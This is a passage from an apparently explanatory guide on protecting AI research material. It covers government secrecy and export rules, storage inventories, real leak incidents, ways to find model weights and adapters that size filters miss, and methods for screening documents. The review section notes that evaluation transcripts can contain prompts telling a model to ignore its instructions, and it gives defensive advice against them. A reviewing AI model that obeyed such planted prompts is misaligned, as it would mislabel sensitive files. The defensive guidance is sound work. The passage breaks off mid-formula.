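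The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-08* (2026) describes three types of waiver for controlled unclassified information (CUI): a general marking waiver, a waiver for old markings, and an emergency waiver that can also suspend other CUI requirements. Agencies may use the emergency waiver only in extremely rare cases, such as a natural disaster or a major system failure, and not because the requirements are inconvenient. They must send all waivers to the office for review. If the office finds that one breaks the rules, the agency has 60 days to amend or rescind it. The office will also publish the waivers on its website, so outsiders will be able to see which agencies have left old records unmarked. The office's *ISOO Notices* page lists a separate notice, 2026-01, on using AI with CUI.

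Neither notice binds the public unless a law or contract makes it binding. An independent researcher can ignore both, as can an AI company that holds no government information, but contractors cannot. The law firm Clark Hill advises contractors who receive information under a waiver to get written directions on the waiver's scope, duration and alternative protections.

### Export controls

Export controls depend on what an item is and where it is going, so they can apply to a private company's unmarked file. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have imposed the first export controls on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe. The rule would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models abroad, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*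 lists the control as 4E091.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, limited the control to certain advanced models whose weights the developer had not published. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains that closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were also exempt, even if their training had passed the rule's threshold of 10^26 computing operations. This exemption is close to the addition test in the one-page guide, because both compare an item with its best public substitute. An unchanged checkpoint could therefore leave the control when another developer released a more powerful open-weight model.

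An exception would have let companies in the US and certain allied countries export otherwise controlled weights to most destinations. The rule also set strict security conditions for storing the most advanced US models abroad. A checkpoint forgotten on a foreign server could have been a legal problem even if nobody had labelled it.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it planned to publish a regulation formalising the withdrawal and to issue a replacement later. Akin Gump reports that the official in charge told enforcement staff not to apply the rule in the meantime. A press release does not normally repeal a regulation, and in November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to determine whether the press release announcing the withdrawal legally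 counted as a rule itself. The law firm Pillsbury, writing about GAO's review, says companies are left to make risk-based decisions about compliance.

A laboratory should neither treat the control as active nor assume it is gone. Before moving unpublished weights to another country, it should check the current export list for a formal repeal or replacement. The withdrawal leaves the rest of the export regulations in place, including controls on other listed technology.

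These regulations have long excluded most information that its owner has made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. As a result, a researcher might need a licence to email a controlled technical method to one colleague abroad, but not to post the same method on a public website. Publication can remove export restrictions even when it increases the security risk, so a reviewer should never take "not subject to export controls" to mean "safe to release".

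### Europe and the UK

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity, whether or not anything has been labelled sensitive. The Act presumes systemic risk when training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how a company can meet this duty. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duty also applies to companies that do not sign.

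Signatories define which attackers their security should withstand, including outsiders and their own staff, and protect the weights until they publish or securely delete them. A model is exempt from the code's security commitment if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. Providers that put a model on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

The European duty suits unmarked weights better than a CUI-style scheme, which relies on someone recognising each sensitive file. The duty covers even a checkpoint that everyone has forgotten. It does much less for a chat thread that explains a training method, because it applies to the model and its surrounding infrastructure. Reviewers therefore still need their own criteria for most research documents.

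The UK government classifies information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET. All information that departments create or handle is at least OFFICIAL, with or without a label, and staff add "SENSITIVE" to OFFICIAL material that needs more care. An unlabelled government file therefore has basic protection, and its originator can raise the level later. Contractors take on these rules through their contracts. A private laboratory's own research has no such default, and the position is much the same in the United States.

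### What NSPM-11 asks of private laboratories

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, instructs government agencies on AI and national security. The published text contains no general duty for private laboratories to label or protect their research.

The closest provision gave several agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced AI technologies. The threats it lists include malicious distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on the original's answers. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, test systems alongside a company or strengthen the security of data centres. A laboratory can decline, but if it accepts, it should ask how the agencies will treat any records it gives them, since their copies may become controlled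 unclassified information (CUI) or classified information.

Companies that sell AI to national security agencies face firmer requirements. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no supplier can disable or materially change a system their staff depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law permits, with exceptions of up to a year. These terms concern control of the systems the government uses and do not specify which of a supplier's old transcripts are sensitive. The memorandum provides for a classified annex, so its public text may not include everything agencies will ask of their contractors.

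### Whether formal schemes suit open research

Official schemes rely on someone being able to decide who should hold a document and then restrict it to those people, whereas open research is shared on the assumption that nobody knows in advance who will make good use of a result. When the Information Security Oversight Office consulted on the CUI rule in 2015, academic and research organisations said the security requirements could be extremely burdensome. Their systems were apparently decentralised and open so that people in many places could share information freely. The organisations could not give a more specific cost without a long study.

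The office replied that the law already required the government to protect this information, and that it would make no sense to drop the protection once a university had a copy. This is convincing for records that an agency supplies, but much less so for research that a university produces itself and intends to publish, because no earlier duty to protect it exists. If every group that trains a model had to build a monitored system before sharing its notes, small groups would probably stop sharing them, while large companies would adapt more easily.

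Leaving the decision to each laboratory also has a drawback. One laboratory may keep a prompting method secret while another publishes it, so the first goes to the trouble of secrecy for very little gain. The history of CUI supports this objection. When more than 100 markings were in use, the government protected some information inadequately and restricted the sharing of other information unnecessarily. But even though the official bodies that issued those markings answered to the same president, it took an executive order in 2010 to start replacing them, and at least one contractor was still making the change in 2026. An AI technique can lose its value in far less time, so a formal scheme could easily arrive too late for the material it was meant to cover.

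The case for mandatory rules is strongest where the subject is narrow and the potential harm is severe, as with nuclear weapon data or the weights of the most capable models. For other material, laboratories would gain more from shared definitions and worked examples than from compulsory marking. The Frontier Model Forum's voluntary tiers for biology tests are a modest start.

Laboratories can also copy the limits that governments place on their own secrecy. Both the classification order and the CUI rule forbid officials to use a marking to hide embarrassing information, and both let people who hold the information challenge a marking without retribution. Researchers often have no right to challenge a restriction they think a company imposed merely because a file makes a model look unsafe. The company can add that right to its sensitivity guide in a sentence and name someone other than the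 file's owner to hear the complaint.

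## Finding where the material is stored and closing open access

Reviewers can apply the sensitivity guide only to files that the organisation knows it has. A research group usually knows where its main code repository is, but it may not know that a contractor's server still holds a copy of last year's checkpoint. The remedy is an inventory of each place the organisation stores files, what it holds and who can access it. Making one requires few judgements about sensitivity, so people without permission to read the files can do most of the work.

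### The inventory in five steps

1. List the storage systems and the person who runs each one. Staff forget systems they no longer use, so check their answers against cloud bills and the list of applications connected to the company's login service.
2. List who and what can read each system, including backup software, AI assistants and anyone with a shared link. Settings pages can mislead, so also try to open some files from outside the company's network without logging in.
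3. Find the copies. Start with the most valuable files and use transfer logs, backup schedules and training records to trace where people and programs have sent them.
4. Assign an owner to every collection, meaning a group of files with a common purpose, such as the checkpoints from one project. The owner decides who keeps access. If the person who created the collection has left, their former manager takes it over.
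5. Record what nobody could examine, and why. Otherwise readers may assume that an unexamined store holds nothing sensitive.

Assigning an owner comes after the search for copies so that one person can take responsibility for every copy of a checkpoint. The three entries below are invented.

| Collection | Owner | Who and what can read it | Known copies | Not examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints from the spring training run | Head of training | 14 engineers, backup software | Training cluster, nightly backup, an outside evaluator's server | The evaluator's server |
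| Transcripts of biology tests | Head of evaluations | All staff, the internal AI assistant | Shared drive, experiment tracker | Nothing |
| Files of a researcher who left in 2024 | None yet | Anyone with the link | Unknown | Two encrypted archives |

The departed researcher's files need attention first. Nobody knows whether they are sensitive, but anyone with the link can read them and nobody is responsible for them.

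### Places that inventories tend to miss

A correctly configured store can still be open to outsiders if someone has leaked a credential, such as a password, key or token. In November 2025, the cloud security company Wiz published *Exposure Report*, a survey of the private firms on the Forbes AI 50 list that have a presence on GitHub. It found leaked credentials at 65% of them. Wiz sells tools for finding such leaks, so it benefits from an alarming result, but it counted only credentials it had verified.

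Many of these credentials were in places that ordinary scans skip, such as employees' own public repositories and deleted forks (copies of a repository that were later removed). One firm with no public repositories had still leaked a credential. At another, a token in a deleted fork gave access to about 1,000 private models. Employees of the same firm had also leaked keys to an experiment tracker, a service that records the settings and results of each training run, and those keys exposed the training data for many private models.

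Notebooks are easy to overlook because researchers think of them as scratch paper. A notebook mixes code, notes and results, and it usually saves each step's output, so a test transcript can survive in it after someone deletes the original. Wiz also found working keys in notebooks and scripts belonging to LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications. LangChain fixed the problem promptly.

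Public logs can also leak credentials. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, scanned 972,546 public AI applications on three hosting platforms. They flagged 936 whose publicly readable logs might have exposed credentials, even though the developers had followed the platform's instructions for storing them. The researchers checked a sample by hand and confirmed many real leaks. Checking only whether staff followed the instructions would have missed these, which is a good reason to test access from outside.

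Personal cloud storage is harder to check because the organisation usually cannot search private accounts. A researcher may have copied a checkpoint to one to finish an experiment at home. The organisation can look for large transfers in its network logs, but otherwise it has to ask staff. They will probably answer more honestly if managers promise not to punish anyone who reports a copy.

Backups keep files that people believe they have deleted. Website tools and package builds (the files bundled into a software release) are easy to miss because staff think of them as ways to publish files, not store them. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic accidentally shipped a file that exposed the source code of its Claude Code tool, according to DPEX Network's *How Basic Oversights Exposed Anthropic's Secrets*.

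Vendors and outside evaluators hold copies that no internal search will reach. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* describes a public storage bucket belonging to 302.ai, a service that routes customers' requests to many AI models. The bucket held 22.72 terabytes of files, including customers' chat logs and some research documents on developing language models. If a laboratory's researcher had uploaded a design note to 302.ai, the laboratory's own settings could not have protected it. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* notes that nobody outside the company knows whether it ran the bucket itself or hired someone else to.

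An experiment by HD Moore of the security company Dragos suggests that prompts can leak in transit too. He sent nearly two million requests to AI services, each with a unique credential or link so he could tell which route had leaked it. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that attackers reused hundreds of the planted keys, some within hours, and that Moore traced them to at least three hosting providers. Systems at one Chinese AI laboratory also opened the planted links, including those in about two-thirds of the requests marked "no data collection". The experiment does not show that every AI provider exposes its customers' conversations, as Techno-Science's *Geheimnisse, die KI anvertraut wurden, von Unbekannten ausgenutzt* notes.

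The inventory should therefore record what material each vendor and evaluator received, which companies they passed it to and when they must delete it. An organisation can ask for written confirmation that the material has been deleted, including from backups. But unless it can inspect the vendor's systems, it should still list the copy as "not examined".

### Anthropic's website files, March 2026

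The public-by-default setting that exposed Anthropic's unpublished files in March 2026 was in a content management system, the software a company uses to prepare and publish web pages. Nolan explains that anyone with some technical knowledge could get a list of the system's files and open them without logging in. A draft could therefore be public even if no page on the website linked to it.

Many of the nearly 3,000 unpublished files seemed to be discarded images, banners and logos. The files also included a plan for a private retreat for European chief executives and a draft announcement of Claude Mythos. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), the store held two versions of the announcement that differed only in the model's name.

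Accounts differ slightly on who found the exposed documents. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* that two security researchers, Roy Paz and Alexandre Pauwels, separately located and reviewed them. Quartz credits Nolan with identifying the data and says both men assessed it at *Fortune*'s request. After *Fortune* told Anthropic about the store on 26 March, the company stopped the public from searching it and retrieving documents.

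Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said its AI tools were not involved. It described the material as early drafts that did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. This fits the accounts of journalists, who did not report finding weights or test transcripts. But the draft revealed that Anthropic considered the model far ahead of any other at cyber tasks, which the company had not yet chosen to disclose.

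The second inventory step would have caught the problem if the website tool was already on the list, because someone could have spent a few minutes trying to open an unpublished file without logging in. But a security team looking for research files might not think to list software that the communications staff use. Labels would have helped much less. A reviewer using the one-page guide could reasonably have cleared the draft for all staff, because announcing a product early is mostly an embarrassment, and the file would have stayed public.

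Unsafe defaults are common enough to justify a separate column in the inventory. Axios' *Researchers uncover servers filled with government secrets* (2024) describes how Veritone, an AI contractor to the US government, left two databases open on the internet. The databases held about 1.6 billion documents, including AI training data and client data from government departments. The database software did not require a login by default.

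### Microsoft's shared link, 2020 to 2023

The kind of outside test that would have revealed Anthropic's exposed files would not have caught an earlier leak at Microsoft. Microsoft's AI researchers put a download link in a public GitHub repository to share some image-recognition models. The link contained an access token that opened the whole storage account, according to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. Anyone who used it could read, overwrite or delete 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

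The storage account looked private because its address gave no access without the token. Administrators also had no list of the tokens that staff had created. To find this kind of opening, an organisation has to search its code and documents for access links, then check what each one opens.

Microsoft (2023) says its scans of old repositories had detected this link, but the finding was "incorrectly marked as a false positive". It says it has since fixed the cause and that the leak exposed no customer data. The episode suggests that a second person should check any dismissed alert about a public link, since it takes little time to open the link and list what it reaches.

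Wiz mainly advises against using this type of token to share files outside the organisation. It also recommends keeping shared files in a separate storage account, so that a careless link could expose only files the organisation had already decided to share.

### Finding model weights without labels

Weight files are easier to find than most research material because their formats are recognizable. In *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) found that two formats, safetensors and GGUF, took up more than 90% of the storage used by language models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

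A GGUF file begins with the letters "GGUF", according to the documentation on Mintlify. A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of its header, followed by the header, which must start with an opening curly bracket, according to Hugging Face. A script can therefore spot a likely weight file from its first nine bytes, even if someone has renamed it "notes.txt".

The header of a safetensors file lists the name, number type and dimensions of every tensor, or block of numbers, in the file. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* explains how to fetch only the header from a remote server. Its script requests the first eight bytes to get the header's length, then requests the header and adds up the parameters. It never downloads the weights, so one person can check a large cloud store without making another copy of its models.

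The script should never load an unknown model, because files in some older formats can run hidden code on the computer that opens them. Wiz notes that the models in Microsoft's exposed account used one of these formats.

A file's hash, or digital fingerprint, shows which model it contains even if the file has been renamed, because identical files have identical hashes. The organisation calculates hashes for its own checkpoints and looks for matches everywhere else. It should also hash popular public models, because files that match them can be ruled out without further examination. Wang and colleagues found 1.18 million exact duplicates among 5.69 million model files on Hugging Face, though the share could be quite different at a private laboratory.

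Changing a single number in a model changes its hash, so matching whole files misses even slightly altered copies. Hashing each tensor separately can find models that have some unchanged parts. For others, Wang and colleagues propose a measure called bit distance. They line up the numbers in two models of the same shape, count the bits that differ and divide by the number of parameters:

bit distance = total differing bits ÷ number of parameters

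Further training mostly changes the least significant bits of a model's weights, so the distance between related models is small. With a cut-off of 4, the method correctly judged whether two models belonged to the same family 93.5% of the time. That is accurate enough for an investigator to use in deciding where to look, but a person should confirm any match.

Training-job logs usually record who ran each job, when it ran and where it saved its output. An investigator can go through the jobs one by one and find out what happened to every checkpoint. If a file is no longer where the job saved it, someone may have deleted it or moved it to a place the inventory doesn't cover. The logs don't record copies that people made later, so the investigator still needs the transfer logs and file scans.

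### Why small adapters and compressed copies escape a size filter

The simplest way to search for weights is to list every very large file. Qwen2.5-7B, a publicly available model with 7.6 billion parameters, takes up about 15 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A search for files over 5 gigabytes would find it if it were stored as a single file, but could miss it if someone had split it into smaller ones.

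Such a search also misses adapters. An adapter is a small set of trained numbers that changes how an existing model behaves. In the most common type, known as LoRA, the developer leaves a large matrix of weights, W, as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B:

W′ = W + AB

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At the smallest setting, called rank 1, A is a single column and B a single row, so the adapter needs only 8,192 numbers to change the whole matrix. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) gives adapter sizes for all of Qwen2.5-7B of about 2.5 million numbers at rank 1 and 81 million at rank 32. At two bytes per number, the files would be about 5 and 162 megabytes.

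Wang and colleagues sampled 1,742 model repositories and found that 388 (22%) contained adapters smaller than 500 megabytes. Together these made up 0.09% of the data. An investigator who ignored everything under 500 megabytes could therefore cover over 99.9% of the data and still miss more than a fifth of the repositories.

Small adapters can contain much of the value of a training run. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) describes an adapter that recovered 73–90% of a fully retrained model's performance on reasoning tests. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B by changing only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. The model's average score on six sets of maths problems rose from 40.3 to 50.1, compared with 55.2 after full training. The comparison is approximate because the untrained and fully trained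 scores come from another paper.

Those 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, are useless without the original model and the fixed matrices that turn them into changes to its weights. The result also depended on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and it may not hold for skills other than maths. But anyone can download the original model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the numbers fit in a chat message. A file scan is unlikely to recognise them, so the training logs may be the only way to find out that they exist.

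Checks based on file size, hashes and bit distance can all miss a compressed copy. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits, which usually lowers quality somewhat. At four bits per parameter, Qwen2.5-7B shrinks from 15 gigabytes to about 4, below the 5-gigabyte cut-off. Its hash no longer matches the original, and bit distance cannot directly compare numbers stored in different formats. The copy may still be complete, because a GGUF file contains everything needed to load the model, according to the specification hosted by Debian.

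Investigators should look for format markers in files of every size and compare the tensor dimensions with those of known models, since quantisation normally leaves those dimensions unchanged. Zipping or encrypting a file hides its markers. A script can unpack ordinary archives, but investigators should list encrypted ones in the inventory as unexamined unless someone has the key. These methods don't find design notes or test transcripts, which people have to search for by content.

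### Closing access before the review

When an inventory turns up a collection open to the public or to the whole organisation, the owner should close that access before having the contents reviewed. Changing a setting may take minutes, while a review can take weeks, and any leak in the meantime would be permanent.

This argument is stronger for public access than for access by all staff, who have contracts with the organisation and need many of the files for their work. Public access should end the same day, except for files the organisation can show it meant to publish. For internal collections, the owner can replace organisation-wide access with a list of the people and programs that have used the files in, say, the past 90 days. Most users will notice no change, and others can ask the owner for access.

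Before changing anything, the owner should save the current settings and the access logs. The saved settings let the owner reverse a mistake, and the logs may show whether outsiders downloaded anything. This evidence can be lost if the owner waits. According to Wiz, Microsoft's cloud service keeps summary records of storage activity for up to 93 days by default, and keeps detailed logs only if someone has switched them on.

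Closing access will break things that depend on it. Web pages may lose their images, public downloads may fail, and an outside evaluator may lose a model halfway through a test. Automated jobs are the most likely to cause trouble, because a job that runs once a month may not appear in recent logs and has no way to request access when it fails. Someone who can restore permissions should be on duty when the change takes effect.

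Microsoft's response shows the value of closing access before investigating, and some of the disruption this causes. Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later. To cancel a link of this type, a company has to replace the key that signed it, which also disables every other link signed with that key. Microsoft put a new link in the public repository on 7 July, so people who wanted the free models probably had a broken link for 13 days. It finished investigating the possible damage on 16 August. If it had waited until then to cut access, the private files would have stayed open for almost eight more weeks.

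Outsiders often find an open store before its owner does, so they need a way to report it. Almost half of the warnings that Wiz sent after its survey of AI firms didn't reach the firm or got no reply. Cybernews found the 302.ai store in early August 2026, and TechRadar reports that it stayed open for another month. A published security address that someone checks every day would shorten such delays.

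Every interim restriction also needs an end date, or it can become permanent because nobody has the job of lifting it. Thirty days is a reasonable starting point for an internal collection. Reviewers can begin with the files that colleagues request most often and release them in batches. If the review is unfinished by the end date, the earlier internal access should return unless the owner gives a written reason for an extension. If reviewers have already found highly restricted material in a collection, it should stay closed until they finish.

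Public access should never return automatically, because a missed deadline would then expose the files again. Extensions also need a maximum length. Microsoft's link was due to expire on 5 October 2021, but the next day someone extended it to 2051.

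## Searching large collections of documents

An inventory shows where the files are but not which are sensitive. A reviewer who reads 60 documents an hour would need about 16,700 hours, or roughly nine years of full-time work, to read a million. Organisations therefore use software to pick out a smaller set for people to read.

Recall and precision measure how well a search finds sensitive documents. Recall is the share of all sensitive documents that the search flags, and precision is the share of flagged documents that are sensitive. Low recall leaves sensitive files unprotected, while low precision wastes reviewers' time. Most tools let the user adjust how many documents are flagged, and flagging more usually raises recall but lowers precision.

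### An example with a million documents

In this example with invented figures, a laboratory has 1,000,000 documents, of which 5,000 are sensitive. Its search finds 90% of the sensitive documents (its recall) and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Harmless | 19,900 | 975,100 | 995,000 |
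| Total | 24,400 | 975,600 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 24,400 documents the search flagged, 4,500 are sensitive, a precision of about 18%. Precision is this low, even though the search correctly classifies about 98% of harmless documents, because there are 199 harmless documents for every sensitive one. Reading all the flagged documents takes about 407 hours, or two weeks for a team of five.

Suppose the laboratory loosens the search to raise recall to 95%, and the false-positive rate increases to 4%. The search now flags 44,550 documents. Reviewers spend another 336 hours to find 250 more sensitive files, or about 80 minutes for each. That time is well spent if the files could contribute to many deaths, but probably not if they would only save a rival a few weeks.

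### Keywords

To prepare a keyword search, someone uses the sensitivity guide and its annex of protected insights to list words that a sensitive document would probably contain, such as project code names, the titles of private tests and the names of dangerous pathogens. They combine these words into a query, which might match a pathogen's name only if "transcript" or "protocol" appears nearby. They run the query, read some of the documents it found and some it didn't, and adjust the terms.

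Anyone can see why a keyword search flagged a file, and adding a new code name to the list takes a minute. The method works well for things with distinctive names but badly for informal writing, because a chat message such as "switching at 70% fixed it" can reveal part of a training method without using any word on the list.

Medical research offers some evidence of how much keywords miss, because experts write long queries to try to find every study on a question. *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (2025) compares such queries with ones written by language models. On one of its two test collections, the experts' queries found 72% of the relevant studies, and only 3.4% of what they returned was relevant. Published studies use standard terms more consistently than chat messages, so keyword searches of a laboratory's own files will probably do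 worse.

The language models' queries had an average recall about 15% below the experts', compared with gaps of 35% and 60% in an earlier study. But with one prompt, recall ranged from 3% to 58% depending on the model. A model can suggest terms that a person has forgotten, but someone should test its query before relying on it.

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, so nobody has to write a list of words. Reviewers first label a set of documents using the guide. Software converts each document into numbers, such as counts of the words in it, and learns which patterns go with a sensitive label. The team tests the classifier on labelled documents kept out of training, chooses the score above which a document is flagged, and runs the classifier on the whole collection.

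Getting enough sensitive examples is difficult. In the invented collection, a random 2,000 documents would contain about ten sensitive ones, which is too few for the classifier to learn much from. The team can add sensitive files it already knows about, but the classifier will then be best at finding more of the same kind.

Searches for sensitive material have mostly been tested on government records. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) uses as its baseline earlier classifiers built to find sentences that reveal internal deliberation, which US agencies may withhold from the public. They were tested on 4,502 sentences from the files of two Clinton White House officials, and 29% of the sentences were deliberative. The best of these earlier classifiers, based on a language model called BERT, had a recall of 71% and a precision of 73%.

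Those figures may overstate performance, because sentences from the same official's files could appear in both the training and the test data. Larooij and Graus cite other work on these records in which a classifier's performance changed when it was tested on a different official's files or against a different reviewer's labels. A laboratory could have the same problem if it trained a classifier on its evaluation team's transcripts and then ran it on engineers' chat messages.

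Another approach is to train a classifier on documents that someone has already marked. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) and *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) both use US diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks, an archive of 251,287 documents with seven kinds of official label. The labels are attractive because trained officials assigned them when the cables were written. But they reflect what diplomats considered sensitive, such as a confidential meeting with a foreign minister, and a classifier trained on them has no obvious way to recognise a recipe for training an AI model.

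### Active learning

Active learning retrains the software on reviewers' decisions as they work. Reviewers start with a few documents they know to be sensitive, and the software ranks the rest by similarity to them. Reviewers read the highest-ranked documents and label each one. The software updates the ranking after every decision or batch, and the reviewers continue until new sensitive documents become rare.

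This saves time because the reading that trains the software is also part of the review. But reviewers may stop too early if a group of sensitive files uses vocabulary that was not in the training examples, because those files can stay near the bottom of the ranking while everything near the top looks harmless. Adding some randomly chosen documents to each batch gives reviewers a chance of finding them.

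Most of the evidence comes from lawsuits, where lawyers must find every document that answers the other side's request. They call these documents "responsive" and call selecting them with software "technology-assisted review". *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) cites 2009 results on a collection of 569,034 emails. Depending on the topic, 0.3% to 1.5% of the emails were responsive, so responsive emails were about as rare as the sensitive files in the invented example. Results ranged from 67% precision with 87% recall to 88% precision with 69% recall.

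At the first of those rates, the invented laboratory would read about 6,430 documents instead of 24,400, and would need 107 hours to do it. Rarity alone therefore doesn't make low precision inevitable. However, judging whether an email is about a given topic is probably easier than judging whether a file would help an attacker.

Cormack and Grossman also tested a version that needs people to label only 2,000 documents, which would take about 33 hours at the same reading speed. The software then scores the remaining documents and estimates the recall and precision at each possible cut-off. Converting the documents into numbers takes less than an hour, after which training and running the software takes eight seconds on ordinary hardware. About 7% of the documents in that test were responsive, and 2,000 labels may be too few for a collection where only 0.5% are sensitive. Cormack and Grossman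 developed the method they tested, so an independent test would be useful.

### Review by a language model

A language model can apply the sensitivity guide directly, without thousands of labelled examples. The work has four steps:

1. Turn the guide into written instructions and add a few worked examples, including hard ones.
2. Give the model one document at a time. Ask it to answer each of the guide's tests, quote the passage that decided the answer, and choose a label.
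3. Compare its labels with those of experienced reviewers on documents that are not in the instructions, and revise the instructions where they go wrong.
4. Run the model on the collection and have people read what it flags.

Reviewers should also read any document that the model fails to process. Some commercial models refuse to discuss pathogens or hacking, so a refusal may be a sign that the document is sensitive.

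#### The opioid documents

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave reported a comparison of two Relativity tools, aiR, which uses a language model, and RAL, which uses active learning. The comparison used 45,004 documents from a public archive of the opioid industry. An expert independently read a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 responsive. Measured against the expert's decisions, aiR had 88% recall and 29% precision, while RAL had 64% recall and 39% precision.

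Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data and concluded that the comparison was unfair. RAL got credit for a document only if a team of contract lawyers also judged it responsive, but nobody checked aiR's choices. When the lawyers had the final say on both, recall was 64% for RAL and 59.5% for aiR. Without the lawyers, recall was 97% for RAL and 88% for aiR.

RAL reached its 97% by selecting 34,409 documents, or 76% of the collection, which makes the result less impressive. Cormack and Grossman accept that a search this broad would usually cost too much. They found that their own method, trained on 2,000 labels, substantially matched aiR. On this evidence, a language model is about as good as a well-run active-learning search, so the choice between them can depend on cost and on where the documents are allowed to be sent.

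The study also shows that a language model can flag many harmless documents. Its figures imply that aiR flagged about 224 of the 1,000 sampled documents, of which 160 were not responsive, giving a false-positive rate of 17%. In the invented collection, the same rate would produce about 172,000 false alarms, which would take nearly 3,000 hours to read. A real laboratory might do much better, since most of its files look nothing like a dangerous transcript, but it should measure the rate on its own files before promising a completion date.

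On a stricter setting, which counted only documents rated "responsive" or "highly responsive", aiR agreed with the expert more closely than the contract lawyers did. Of the documents that either aiR or the expert called responsive, 42% were chosen by both, compared with 32% for the lawyers and the expert. But aiR offered only two usable settings and no principled way to choose between them, while active learning ranks every document and lets the organisation choose any cutoff.

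The opioid lawsuits were also widely reported, so a language model's training data may have included a good deal about the subject, an advantage the model would not have when searching for an unpublished training method. Redgrave has kept its instructions to the model confidential, which makes the result hard to repeat.

#### The White House sentences

Larooij and Graus tested language models on the White House sentences described above. They compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, a low-cost commercial model from Google, with Qwen3.5 9B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card in the organisation's own building. They tried eight ways of asking the question. The results below are for all 4,502 sentences.

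| Tool and instructions | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier BERT classifier | 71% | 73% |
| Local model, plain question | 46% | 71% |
| Local model, with legal definitions and reasoning steps | 75% | 54% |
| Local model, with definitions, steps and five hard examples | 80% | 54% |
| Local model, up to three copies voting | 40% | 77% |
| Commercial model, plain question | 81% | 55% |
| Commercial model, with legal definitions and reasoning steps | 78% | 51% |

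Giving the local model the legal criteria and asking it to work through them raised its recall from 46% to 75%. This supports giving a model the sensitivity guide instead of just asking whether a document is sensitive. Larooij and Graus added the criteria and the step-by-step reasoning at the same time, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. The commercial model did slightly worse with the same additions.

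The local model missed more when copies of it voted on each sentence. A second copy received the sentence and the first copy's answer, and a third resolved any disagreement. This variant had the lowest recall of all, so adding AI reviewers does not necessarily make a search safer.

These tests used single sentences, but longer documents give the model more chances to raise a false alarm. If a model wrongly flags 2% of harmless sentences, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one sentence in 64% of harmless 50-sentence documents. The laboratory can have the model judge longer passages, or require stronger evidence before flagging a whole file because of one sentence.

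Both models were cheap for their time, and stronger ones may do better. Neither this test nor the opioid study used AI research records. Among such records, evaluation transcripts often contain prompts that testers wrote to make a model ignore its instructions, and the reviewing model might follow them. The laboratory should give the reviewing model no tools and accept only answers in a fixed format. It can also plant known attack transcripts among the files to check whether the model still labels them correctly.

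The quoted passage helps reviewers check a decision quickly. They should be more cautious about the model's reasons, because Larooij and Graus warn that a model's explanations can be plausible without being correct.

### Combining the methods

A laboratory will usually do best with several methods. Keywords can find the named projects and private tests in the annex within hours. Active learning suits the many documents that remain, and reviewers' first labels can also show whether the guide is clear. A language model can then read the highest-ranked documents and help decide which ones people should read first.

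Recall depends on how the methods are combined. If active learning catches 95% of the sensitive files and a language model then wrongly clears 10% of those, the combined recall is 85.5%. Flagging every file that either method selects catches more sensitive files but gives people more to read. For material that could cause extreme harm, the language model should therefore change only the order in which people read the files and never clear a file by itself.

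All four methods normally assess documents one at a time, so they miss aggregation unless someone looks for it. Reviewers can search separately for each fact that the annex lists under a protected insight, then check whether any person or program can open documents that together contain all of those facts.

Search software cannot read a photograph of a whiteboard or a recording of a meeting until someone converts it to text. A search that skips such files will flag nothing in them, even if they contain sensitive material. The laboratory should count them separately as unsearched, along with any encrypted archives in the inventory.

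### Estimating what the search missed

The search in the hypothetical example missed 500 sensitive documents. A real laboratory would not know how many its search had missed, but it can estimate the number by having people read a random sample of the unflagged documents. Reading a sample of 3,000 takes 50 hours at one minute each.

Finding nothing sensitive in the sample does not prove that nothing is there. If a share *p* of the unflagged documents is sensitive, the chance that 3,000 random documents contain none is:

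(1 − p)^3000

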